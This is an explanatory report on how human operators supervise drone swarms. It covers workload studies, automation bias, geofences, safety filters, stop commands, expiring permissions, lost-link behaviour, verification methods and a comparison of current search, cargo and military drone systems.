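The table compares four ways of working with the 100 drones. It assumes that each manoeuvre involves five drones, that reading a plan for the whole group takes three minutes, and that software passes on only one request in ten as an exception.

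| Way of working | Operator's work per minute | Judgement the operator no longer makes |
|---|---|---|
| Decide for each drone | 75 seconds | None of the 100 drones' decisions, but many come late |
| Order whole manoeuvres | 15 seconds | Which drones go, and by which route |
| Approve a plan every 20 minutes | 9 seconds | Which alternatives to consider |
| Veto exceptions | 7.5 seconds | Which events deserve attention |

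The savings come from looking less closely. Three minutes for a plan that covers 100 drones is 1.8 seconds per drone.

*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes a typical manoeuvre. The operator picks a building and orders the swarm to survey it. Software chooses the nearest suitable drones, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The drones plan their own routes, do the survey and fly back, so the operator gives one order instead of assigning five drones and planning five routes.

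An operator can also draw the order on a map. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, tested with up to 50 simulated vehicles, in which a person shades the areas to explore in blue and the areas to avoid in green. The drawing stays the same whether the group has five vehicles or 50, and the vehicles follow it until the person changes it, so the operator needn't redraw anything when vehicles drop out. But the drawing doesn't show whether the remaining vehicles are enough, so the operator has to check that separately.

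*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) reports a user study in which people moved a group by either steering a robot directly or giving it herding commands. They rated their workload at 11.87 on a 21-point scale when steering and 9.66 when giving commands. The higher-level commands reduced workload only modestly because people still had to watch the group's shape and decide when to switch commands.

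When a person approves plans, software draws up the options and the person makes the final choice. The planner in *Multi-Robot Task Planning to Secure Human Group Progress* (Godet, Lesire and Bit-Monnot, 2023) suggests actions to a handful of operators, along with which robots should carry them out. An operator can reject a poor suggestion, but may never think of a better one that the planner left out. Approval is also easy only while the plans work. In a study with 18 volunteers, *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) reports that stress was lower when a plan's steps ran without help, and rose when steps failed and the volunteers had to go back to the language model that did the planning.

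An operator who has a veto is "on the loop". In an example from *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008), a drone lands by itself unless the operator disconnects the autopilot and takes over.

Approval and veto differ most when the operator can't keep up. When 75 seconds of work arrives each minute, the operator can handle only four requests in five. If each drone must wait for approval, about 20 of the 100 will be waiting at any moment, for about five minutes each. If drones can act unless vetoed, none of them waits, but one action in five goes ahead unreviewed. A parcel drop near people should therefore require approval, while a veto is enough for a choice between two search blocks.

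### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best-known evidence that one person can manage a group this large comes from Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*. They studied the last field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, which developed swarms of drones and ground robots for use in towns. The exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

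Two trained commanders took turns running the swarm from a room with no view of it. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a model of the town, and gave orders by starting phases of a prepared plan or choosing manoeuvres from a menu. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

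The team measured the commander's workload during 12 of its 20 shifts. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, and 60 or more counted as overload.

In the main shifts, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 virtual ones that the commander handled in the same way. Four of the 12 shifts used only virtual vehicles because rain forced the team into a hotel conference room, and two others used only about 30 real ones.

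Overload appeared in 377 of the 12,181 usable workload estimates, or 3.1%, though Adams and colleagues report 3.2%. The overload totaled roughly half an hour, and the average workload was 47.

The overload came in clusters. On the day important visitors watched, the commander launched as many vehicles as possible and was overloaded in 16% of the estimates during the first 35 minutes, but in only 5% after the visitors left. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted four and a quarter minutes and came the next day, when the radio network kept failing. The low average is less reassuring than it looks, because a commander supervising a swarm over a flood would also be needed most when something had gone wrong.

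The commanders described the same weakness. They found the work hardest when they couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles. In one shift it mixed real and virtual drones, and a commander had to pick out the virtual ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander described feeling "red lined". On another occasion, the commander said "We were flying blind" when the vehicles' positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, long enough for a drone flying at 15 metres per second to travel 450 metres.

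The study has three limitations as evidence about supervision. The first is that both commanders belonged to the team that developed the system, and the researchers who ran the study were part of the same project. A fire officer with a week's training might do much worse.

Second, the workload estimates had gaps. No eye tracker fitted with the headset, so the team estimated visual workload from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. One of the commanders considered visual workload the largest part of the job. The noise meter failed in every shift, and the team replaced the missing readings with plausible random values. Stress also raised the estimates of physical effort, which may have exaggerated the overload on the visitors' day.

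Third, although the commanders completed their missions, the study measured their workload and did not score their decisions. Printed tags similar to QR codes represented hazards such as explosives or hostile people. Software looked up each tag in a table, so no one had to judge whether a blurred figure on a roof was a threat. Adams and colleagues note that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more mistakes and give the commander more work.

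The commander also had help. Other people swapped batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the software that passed on the orders. A second OFFSET team, led by Northrop Grumman, had one person direct 174 vehicles during the same exercise. But Taranta and colleagues report that over several exercises the team had settled on five human roles, because each was about as much as one person could handle:

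- a commander who set the mission's goals;
- an operator who turned them into orders;
- an engineer who watched the network and the vehicles' condition;
- an officer in charge of launches, recovery and safety;
- field staff who maintained the vehicles.

The ratio of 174 vehicles to one person counts only the operator.

### What pilots lose track of

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much supervisors know about their vehicles, which the OFFSET study didn't measure. Six experienced drone pilots each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings in a city centre. The drones flew themselves, and the pilot could reroute them or take over one at a time. The simulation paused three times in each seven-minute mission so the pilot could answer questions about the drones and the mission without looking at the display.

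| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the drones' status (1 is perfect) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Score on the mission's progress (1 is perfect) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

With ten drones, the pilots still knew roughly how the mission was going but had lost track of which drones had stopped and why. Inspection performance declined less. Fifteen drones covered about 480 of the 532 points, so part of the fall in output per drone may be because they were running out of points to inspect.

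The pilots also adjusted routes to finish sooner when they had five drones, while with 15 most of them left the drones alone and dealt with alerts. One pilot said that five would be comfortable in the real world and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator. Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, and the study tested only one interface. But it suggests why a veto can be less effective than it sounds. A person who has stopped following the details takes longer to work out what is wrong and so may intervene too late, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

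### When the group suddenly grows or shrinks

Most studies keep the number of vehicles fixed, but a real group can lose drones to smoke and get them back when a radio link returns. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examines how such changes affect the person watching. It reports two online studies with 34 participants in total. Each participant watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participant named its colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7.

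People generally found a clip of 12 drones, for example, no harder, and sometimes easier, after a clip of 10 than after another clip of 12. After a clip of 14, they found it as hard or harder. Hunt and colleagues conclude that people can ease into a larger group, and that some of the effort lingers after a small reduction. These small changes in group size made little difference to how often people named the right colour.

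When the number of drones changed by eight or more, however, the earlier clip no longer affected the workload ratings, but accuracy fell after an increase and rose after a decrease. Several participants described sudden increases as stressful. Hunt and colleagues suggest bringing drones in gradually where possible, and using large changes to clear the lingering workload. The first suggestion is sensible for a rescue service whose drones reappear together from behind a tower block, since software could hand them back to the operator two at a time. The second has much less support, because nobody tested whether a sudden large change helps an operator who has other work to do.

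The participants were members of the public doing a task that software would normally do. Hunt and colleagues expect real operators to spend more of their time giving orders and handling new problems. Losing a drone also creates work that the clips did not include, such as deciding whether to send another to the same roof.

### Accepting advice too readily

An operator who approves plans or vetoes exceptions depends on the software's advice and may rely on it too much, a tendency called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. People follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it (an error of omission). An operator might send a parcel drone to an empty roof in the flooded district because the software marked a person there, or overlook a person the software didn't mark.

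Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured the first kind of error in *What is Human in Judgment?* by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. When an AI's recommendation was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%.

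Training may explain the gap between the cadets and the public, but the study can't prove it, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were better at the task from the start. Everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which *Trusting the Tool* lists as a known way to reduce over-reliance. Operators who see the software's choice first, as on most approval screens, may follow bad advice more often.

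People can also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues describe how the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, about 45% of trials in both groups counted as rejecting correct advice. That figure probably exaggerates the distrust, because it counts everyone who kept their answer, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people who were already right.

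The effort it takes to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. An operator with the same doubts will therefore use a four-click veto less often than a one-click veto.

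*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the result, and the effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. This is encouraging for trained drone operators, but they may be working under heavy load, which is when software advice is most useful. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review of aviation, medical and military studies that found people were especially likely to skip their own checks when their minds were busy.

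Explanations don't reliably reduce over-reliance. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase it, and they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. If an alert reports a hot patch on a petrol station roof, a supervisor can quickly check it by comparing the heat image with an ordinary photograph, whereas a paragraph of reasons mainly makes the alert sound convincing.

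### When almost nothing happens

Too little work can also be a problem, because a person who only watches loses concentration. Suppose the drones take five actions a minute that the operator could veto, and one in 1,000 is wrong. The operator would then see a wrong action every 200 minutes on average, and would have a 41% chance of seeing none in a three-hour shift. After hundreds of correct actions, the operator has little reason to keep looking closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

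The OFFSET study can't show how well a commander would stay alert with little to do. Its lowest workload estimate was 28.7, above the threshold of 25 for too little work, and the commanders always had vehicles to launch or problems to fix. The aircraft experiment can't show this either, because people had to answer every recommendation and never had to notice something the software had missed.

A rescue service could test its operators by adding a few simulated faults, such as a drone leaving its search block, to the display during quiet periods and recording how many they catch. The display would have to reveal each test immediately afterwards, and the test must never send a command to a real drone.

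### Supervising a mission and judging a reaction

In the OFFSET exercise, a vehicle could respond to a tag it recognised without an order from the commander. The commander supervised the mission by deciding where the swarm should look and what it should do next. The claim that one person can supervise 100 vehicles covers only this kind of supervision. It does not cover judging whether the evidence for an event justifies what the vehicles are about to do.

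The second job also grows with the number of vehicles, even if ordering whole manoeuvres keeps the first one small. At the false-alarm rate from the earlier example, 100 drones would raise about one false alarm a minute. If the operator spends 30 seconds checking each one and another 15 seconds a minute ordering manoeuvres, they would be busy for three-quarters of every minute, and three out of four urgent alerts would arrive during that time.

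Some reactions can't wait for an operator's decision. In the simulated ship defence by Raboin and colleagues, the best team typically gained 19 seconds, and a single 15-second decision would use up most of that even if the operator began at once.

Dividing the work between people helps if each has a clear area. In the last OFFSET shift, two commanders each took half of their team's part of the town. The one whose workload was measured was never overloaded, though the other felt busier than usual because the two had to coordinate. Over the flooded district, one person could direct the search while another judged alerts and approved parcel drops. Eight drones would raise about five false alarms an hour, so one operator could do both jobs until a real fire set off several alarms while a parcel drone was waiting for approval.

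## Limits that hold when nobody intervenes

While an operator checks one alarm, other drones may already be reacting to their own, and a drone behind a tower block can't receive a veto. In both cases, only the limits built in before take-off still apply.

| Limit | Example over the flooded district | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay out of the helicopters' approach to the hospital | The map or the drone's position is wrong |
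| Time | Be back within 25 minutes | A headwind slows the flight home |
| Speed and distance | Fly slowly near people and stay 10 metres from other drones | A gust pushes the drone faster or closer |
| Approval | Never drop a parcel without the operator's consent | The approval arrives late, after the person has moved |

### Fences and locks

A geofence is a boundary stored on the drone. PX4, an open-source autopilot, acts only after the drone has crossed the boundary, according to its manual, *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. If the boundary must not be crossed, the manual recommends a second fence inside the first, with a gap of at least the stopping distance, v²/2a. A drone travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres, and more with a tailwind. At half that speed it needs 9.4 metres, so a speed limit near the fence reduces the gap required.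 The drone might hover at the inner fence and shut down its motors at the outer one.

A geofence protects people only if it is in the right place. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a 500-drone light show in Orlando in December 2024 in which several drones collided and one seriously injured a child. The operator found that the show was misaligned by 7°, enough to move a point 100 metres from the centre by 12 metres, and that this had put the geofence too close to the audience. The geofence was also set to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre.

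PX4 can also send a drone home after a set flight time, but this feature is off by default.

For tasks that always need approval, the safest design keeps the parcel hook locked until the operator's message arrives and gives the mission-planning software no way to unlock it. Giacomossi and colleagues propose a similar separation for flight safety, treating the group's planner as untrusted and placing a monitor on separate hardware between it and the flight controls. The monitor slows a drone with a failing motor, lands one whose position fix is too poor, and sends one home when heartbeat signals stop. By their calculation, it must catch more than 99.91% of flight-critical faults to meet their crash target. They have not built or flown the design.

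### A filter for two drones on a collision course

A safety filter, which blocks or alters actions that would break a limit, often uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive when the vehicles are safe and zero at the limit. For two robots a distance d apart that must keep at least R between them, *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) uses h = d² − R². In its simplest form, the filter allows only actions that satisfy

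dh/dt ≥ −γh.

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and at zero it can't shrink at all.

Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 10 metres per second each, so they close at 20 metres per second. Let R = 10 metres and γ = 0.5 per second. At distance d, the condition caps the closing speed at γ(d² − R²)/2d.

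| Distance between the drones | h | Highest closing speed allowed | Speed of each drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 9,900 | 24.8 m/s | 10 m/s, unchanged |
| 50 m | 2,400 | 12 m/s | 6 m/s |
| 20 m | 300 | 3.8 m/s | 1.9 m/s |
| 10 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter starts to slow the drones when they are about 81 metres apart, and each has to brake at about 2.5 metres per second squared. With γ = 1, it would start slowing them at 42 metres, and each drone would have to brake about twice as hard.

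The guarantee assumes that the drones can carry out the filter's commands. *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) states this condition for its own filter, which is safe as long as the robot tracks its velocity commands accurately. Strong wind can make that impossible. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes a show with 500 drones over Melbourne's harbour in July 2023. Winds reached 18.5 metres per second, more than twice the drones' limit. Even at full power, the motors could not hold the drones in position, and several collided. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another, but a filter could not have held them in position either.

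The drones also have to share the duty of avoiding collisions correctly. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compares safety filters for simulated road vehicles that each have a backup manoeuvre for emergencies. In one version, each vehicle took half the duty and checked its own move against a prediction of the other's backup manoeuvre. When both departed from those predictions, nothing limited how close they could get. In 4 of 60 runs, the vehicles reached positions where the backup no longer guaranteed safety, though none collided. The best version avoided this without a central computer and took 12.6 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 available.

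Larger groups have more pairs of vehicles to check. In a group of eight drones, each drone belongs to seven pairs. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) uses an auction to divide responsibility for the pairs, so that each vehicle enforces fewer limits while the group still covers every pair. If only one drone in each pair enforced that pair's limit, each drone would enforce an average of 3.5 limits instead of seven.

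A filter can also stop the mission. The two drones in the example end up hovering 10 metres apart, each blocking the other. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) reports that robots with conflicting goals sometimes deadlock like this, safe but unable to finish their tasks. In a crowd, there may be no action that satisfies the limits for every neighbour.

### Telling a hundred drones to stop

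Suppose an operator sends a stop order to 100 drones five times, and each message has an independent 50% chance of reaching each drone. A drone receives at least one of the five messages with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.969. The chance that all 100 drones receive the order is therefore 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 0.04, and on average about three drones don't receive it and carry on.

Repeating a message fourteen times would raise the chance of reaching all 100 drones to 99%, if each loss is independent. Repeats don't help a drone that stays behind a tower block throughout. A separate radio helps when the main network is congested or has crashed. The OFFSET system that Taranta and colleagues describe has an emergency channel on which one command makes every drone land and switch off its motors.

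An order may not make the group safe even if it arrives. Over Melbourne, the pilot's first order to hold position failed because no drones were selected on the screen. Five seconds later, a second order reached every drone still connected. Within about a minute the ground computer had lost contact with almost 400 drones, most of which came down in the harbour, and the operator lost 427 in all. The ATSB considered that ordering the whole group home was likely to cause multiple collisions. In Orlando, the pilot judged it safer to let the rest of the show continue than to pause it, and the remaining drones landed without further incident. A stop command is of little use unless the group has a rehearsed way to stop, such as a separate height for each drone.

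### Permission that runs out

A stop command is dangerous when it fails, because a drone that doesn't receive it keeps going. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes early tests in which a robot went out of range just before the stop command, and its motor controller kept carrying out the last message it had received. The researchers used a button that the operator had to keep pressing for the robot to move, and a watchdog timer that stopped the motors if control signals stopped arriving.

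In computer science, a lease is a right that expires unless its holder renews it. The safety property in *T-Lease* (2021) is that whenever a holder has an unexpired lease, the computer that granted it must also have a record of that lease. A drone's permission to fly, or to enter one street, can work in the same way. The operator can stop the group by no longer renewing its permissions, without having to send any drone a message. If the group loses radio contact, the mission ends but the limit still holds.

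The designer has to choose how long a permission lasts. Suppose the laptop sends a renewal every second and half the renewals get lost.

| Permission lasts | Needless stops among 100 drones | Distance flown after the last renewal, at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | About three a minute | Up to 150 metres |
| 20 seconds | About one every six hours | Up to 300 metres |

An attacker could record an old lease renewal and send it again, so each renewal needs a signature and a timestamp. Drones may pass on the operator's renewals but must not create their own, or an isolated group could keep itself flying indefinitely. Approvals should expire too. If the operator approves a parcel drop at 10:00 and the message spends five minutes in a queue, the person may no longer be standing on that side of the roof.

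### When the link goes silent

Somebody has to decide in advance what the drone does when its permission runs out or the operator's signal disappears.

| Lost-link behaviour | Where it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone can navigate and has a clear route home | A whole group may collide on the way |
| Land | The position fix or battery is failing | The drone comes down on a road, a person or water |
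| Hold | The interruption is short | The drone blocks the airspace and drains its battery |
| Continue | The task can't hurt anyone | Nobody can correct or stop it |

Designers usually combine several fallback responses. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), a drone hovers during a temporary loss of service and returns to base if communication is gone for good. If it can no longer navigate, it looks for a place to land, and if it can't land safely, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. By default, the PX4 autopilot holds position for a set time before it acts on most failures, which gives the operator a chance to take over.

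Settings that look harmless can interact badly. The manufacturer's manual for the DeltaQuad drone says that if an operator pauses it in mid-air with its lost-link response switched off and the link then fails, the drone will keep holding until the link returns or the battery runs low.

Returning home is harder for a group than for one drone, because a single radio failure can send every drone back at once. Giving each drone its own height before take-off would also reduce the risk of collisions during the return.

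*Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) points out that connection dropouts are expected in real flights, so a drone that stopped its task at every one would finish little work. In *A Communication-Efficient Digital Twin Framework for PSO-Based Swarm Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance* (2024), simulated drones that lose contact while looking for a leak continue with the last information they received from the group. They also move at random through obstacle-free space, which may bring them back into contact.

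Jamming makes continuing the mission more attractive, because the other three behaviours let whoever controls the jammer send the drones home, bring them down or freeze them in place. *DesCert* (2022) describes a rule under which a drone that goes three seconds without a heartbeat from the ground station flies to a rally point and tries for five seconds to reconnect. If it fails, it flies home. Otherwise it resumes the mission, but the third such interruption sends it home even if it reconnects. Three well-timed bursts, about ten seconds of jamming in total, could therefore end the mission.

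Drones told to ignore jamming can continue their mission, but their operator can't veto their actions or stop them where an adversary is active, and they act on increasingly outdated information. For the flooded district, it would be better to decide separately for each task what a drone does when it loses contact. A drone could finish photographing its assigned blocks without contact and then return at a fixed time, because jamming can't extend a deadline stored on board. Its permission to drop parcels should end as soon as it loses the link. Some parcels would go undelivered, but jamming could not lead to unsupervised drops.

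### What testing can prove about a group

In model checking, a computer explores every state that a model of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds none, the rule holds for the model, though the real drones may differ from it.

The number of states a group of robots can be in grows exponentially with the size of the group. If each robot can be in one of six states, such as searching or avoiding an obstacle, five robots have 7,776 combinations and 20 have about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites work in which models close to the robots' real software were practical to check only for fewer than four robots. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) describes a shortcut for identical robots that counts how many are in each state without tracking which ones. This reduces the combinations for 20 robots to 53,130, but the counts can't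 show that one particular robot is about to hit another.

For larger groups, engineers estimate the risk from many simulated missions, a method called statistical model checking. If 1,000 independent runs produce no violation, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below three in 1,000. Estimating the risk of rare accidents takes far more runs. Supporting Giacomossi and colleagues' target of fewer than one collision between drones per billion flight hours would take about three billion simulated hours without a collision. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, need less simulation because they test simple situations separately and combine the results to estimate the risk in more complicated ones.

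The results of all those runs depend on how accurate the simulator is. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested five robots that fetched items in a mock cloakroom 3.7 metres square. No robot was supposed to enter the area in front of the fire exit, and no more than one was supposed to be in the buffer around it. Each trial lasted 200 seconds.

| | Simple simulation | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
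|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Average time with a robot in front of the exit | 14 seconds | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| Average time with more than one robot in the buffer | – | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |

All three versions broke the rule, and a model checker using the simulation data produced an example of how. The problem appeared in the simulations, which understated it. Five physical trials are too few to measure the gap exactly, and the cameras lost sight of some robots part of the time. The robots only moved at random and avoided obstacles, and they had no information about where the exit was. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest putting a radio beacon at the door that robots would keep away from.

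No test covers everything, so software can also check during the mission whether the vehicles are following the rules. At NASA's Langley Research Center, drones carried monitors that warned of dangerous changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a proof that the monitors' code was correct, which made the monitors less likely to cause errors themselves. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) predicts whether a simulated group will break a rule later in its flight. Its method allows for conditions that differ from those in the training data, though in its drone test the reference speed changed only from 6 to 5.9.

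*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on robot groups and found that only 1% had flown more than three drones outdoors. Its collision monitor ran on up to eight drones over 140 individual flights, including six by the whole group. Each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for satellite positioning error, and broadcast it. If its box overlapped another drone's, it took avoiding action. The eight drones did not collide.

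Each check took about half a second, most of it spent on broadcasting. A group of 100 would have over 12 times as many boxes to send, so radio capacity would probably limit the method before computing speed did. With only one millisecond to compute, two drones' boxes were so loose that they overlapped and raised an alarm, but with 50 milliseconds the boxes were tighter and did not overlap.

### Lawful vehicles that block the way together

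Only one robot at a time may be in the cloakroom's buffer. Checking each robot separately misses violations of group rules like this one, so *AERoS* (2023) sets out a process for writing and testing safety requirements for the behaviour of the whole group.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco showed the same effect. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the requests arrived in a spike and created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote staff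 handle each car as a separate case. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of cars getting stuck in an earthquake, flood or fire.

Asking for confirmation is a sensible limit for one car, but it can block a road when every car asks at once. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This shortens the queue but removes some of the checks.

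The drones over the flood could do the same in the air. Suppose all eight lose contact and hover 50 metres apart in a line along the river. Each is inside its permitted area and well beyond the 10-metre minimum distance. Together they form a barrier 350 metres long across the route helicopters use to carry people out, and a helicopter that needs a 100-metre gap can't pass through it. No drone has broken a limit, so a safety filter on each would correct nothing.

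A limit on the group can prevent this, for example by allowing no more than two drones in the helicopter corridor. Counting the drones needs radio contact, but permissions that expire can enforce the limit without it. The laptop issues two slots for the corridor, each valid for three minutes, and a drone may not enter without one. A drone must leave before its slot expires, and the laptop doesn't reissue the slot until then, even if the drone has lost contact. If the radio fails, no drone can get a new slot, so the corridor empties within three minutes unless a drone breaks down inside it. The lost-link behaviour must therefore make a drone in the corridor fly out before it holds position.

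## What groups in use today decide for themselves

*Disse bruker drone til å finne deg* (Huse, 2026) reports that Norwegian Red Cross volunteers took drones on almost 1,500 searches in 2025. They fly the drones themselves and look for missing people with infrared cameras. *The BVLOS revolution continues*, an article paid for by the drones' manufacturer, Skydio, reports that the US aviation regulator gave Las Vegas police permission in September 2025 for one pilot to look after up to four drones at once, and that twelve more public safety agencies followed in 2026. The pilot sends each drone to a call or starts a prepared route, and software handles the flying.

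Other groups leave more decisions to software, but not always the same ones. Useful points of comparison are who sets the operating area; who divides the work; who identifies the missing person, delivery point or target; who approves the action; and who can stop it.

The table compares six systems reported in 2026 on these questions. Novosibirsk State University in Russia and the companies Tashi Network and DroneVerse in India developed search drones. Ukraine's army uses a system for cargo drones. The US companies Auterion and Shield AI and the Swedish company Scaleout tested software for armed drones. In a demonstration, a company shows its system doing a planned task, while a trial tests how well the system copes in different scenarios. Routine use means people rely on the system for ordinary work.

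| System | Status | Sets the area | Divides the work | Identifies the object | Approves the action | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drones, Novosibirsk | Newly developed | Operator | Operator, drone by drone | Software on each drone | No approval step reported | A drone that finds someone can send the others home |
| Search drones, Delhi region | Trial by the makers | People, beforehand | The drones | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
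| Cargo drones, Ukraine | Routine in at least one unit | Operator | Not reported; software plans the routes | Operator | Operator, by flying the last stage | Operator, by taking over a drone |
| Auterion, Maryland | Demonstration | Operator | Operator picks one point per drone | Operator | Operator, with one button | Operator, until pressing the button |
| Shield AI, Oklahoma | Demonstration | People, in a plan loaded before launch | The plan; software sets timing and formation | Operator | Operator | Operator |
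| Scaleout, Sweden | Demonstration | People, beforehand | Only one drone | Software, within limits set by people | Nobody after the start button | Standby pilot |

A Bloomberg reporter watched the Maryland demonstration. The accounts of the other five rest mainly on announcements by a company, a university or a ministry, so they are better evidence of how the designers divided the decisions than of how reliably the systems work.

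### Setting the area and the routes

UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies* reports how Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes its cargo system. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates collision-free routes for all the drones. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator sees them all on one screen, can switch between them with a click, and flies each one by hand only in the final minutes.

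LB.ua reports the same statement slightly differently, writing that the operator *can* take manual control at the end. If the takeover is optional, a drone might complete a delivery with nobody watching where the load comes down. A required takeover puts a person in charge of the delivery but limits how many drones one person can handle. If the last stage takes three minutes and drones arrive two minutes apart, the fifth drone has to wait four minutes for the operator.

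The ministry reports that one battalion doubled the number of loads it delivered over a month. Neither news report gives the totals, so some of the gain may have come from extra drones or better weather.

Pasika, a control system made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, works in a similar way. Hambling's Forbes article *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders* (2025) reports that the operator picks places on a map and the software keeps the drones out of one another's way as they fly there. Its makers say it is not an autonomous swarm and call it a "human-centered coordination layer". Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* attributes the wider move towards one operator for several drones to Ukraine's shortage of soldiers, and Skydio likewise presents its four-drone approvals as a way round a shortage of staff. Automating the flying can meet both needs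 while people still choose where the drones go.

Operators of the Novosibirsk system make more of the choices themselves. CNews' *В России научились управлять роем БПЛА без подключения к интернету* reports that they use an app to give each drone its own route and task, although the headline calls the drones a swarm.

### Who takes over a missing drone's work

One way to judge whether a group of drones is a swarm is to look at what happens when one drops out. With the Las Vegas system, the pilot sends another drone to relieve one with a low battery. In Novosibirsk, each drone stores its own route, and CNews mentions no way for the others to finish it. An operator would presumably have to send another drone to search the area that was missed.

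Business Standard's *India tests edge-native drone swarms that adapt, decide and act* describes a simulated search and rescue in which Indian drones shared out work as the bidding methods are designed to do. They divided the area among themselves, and when one had to return with a low battery, the others divided up its part of the search. They could do this without a control station because each drone kept an up-to-date copy of the whole plan.

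The trial was an easy version of the problem, though. It lasted 72 hours but covered only 20,000 square metres, less than three football pitches, so distance alone was unlikely to break the radio links. A drone that leaves with a low battery can also tell the others it is going, so they didn't have to work out why it had stopped transmitting.

Several reports say Shield AI's aircraft have the same ability, but the company's own account doesn't. In the Oklahoma test, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several Hornet drones, made by the European company Destinus, alongside a V-BAT, a larger aircraft that relayed radio messages. MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026) reports that people loaded the plans before launch and that the software adapted flight paths when updates arrived.

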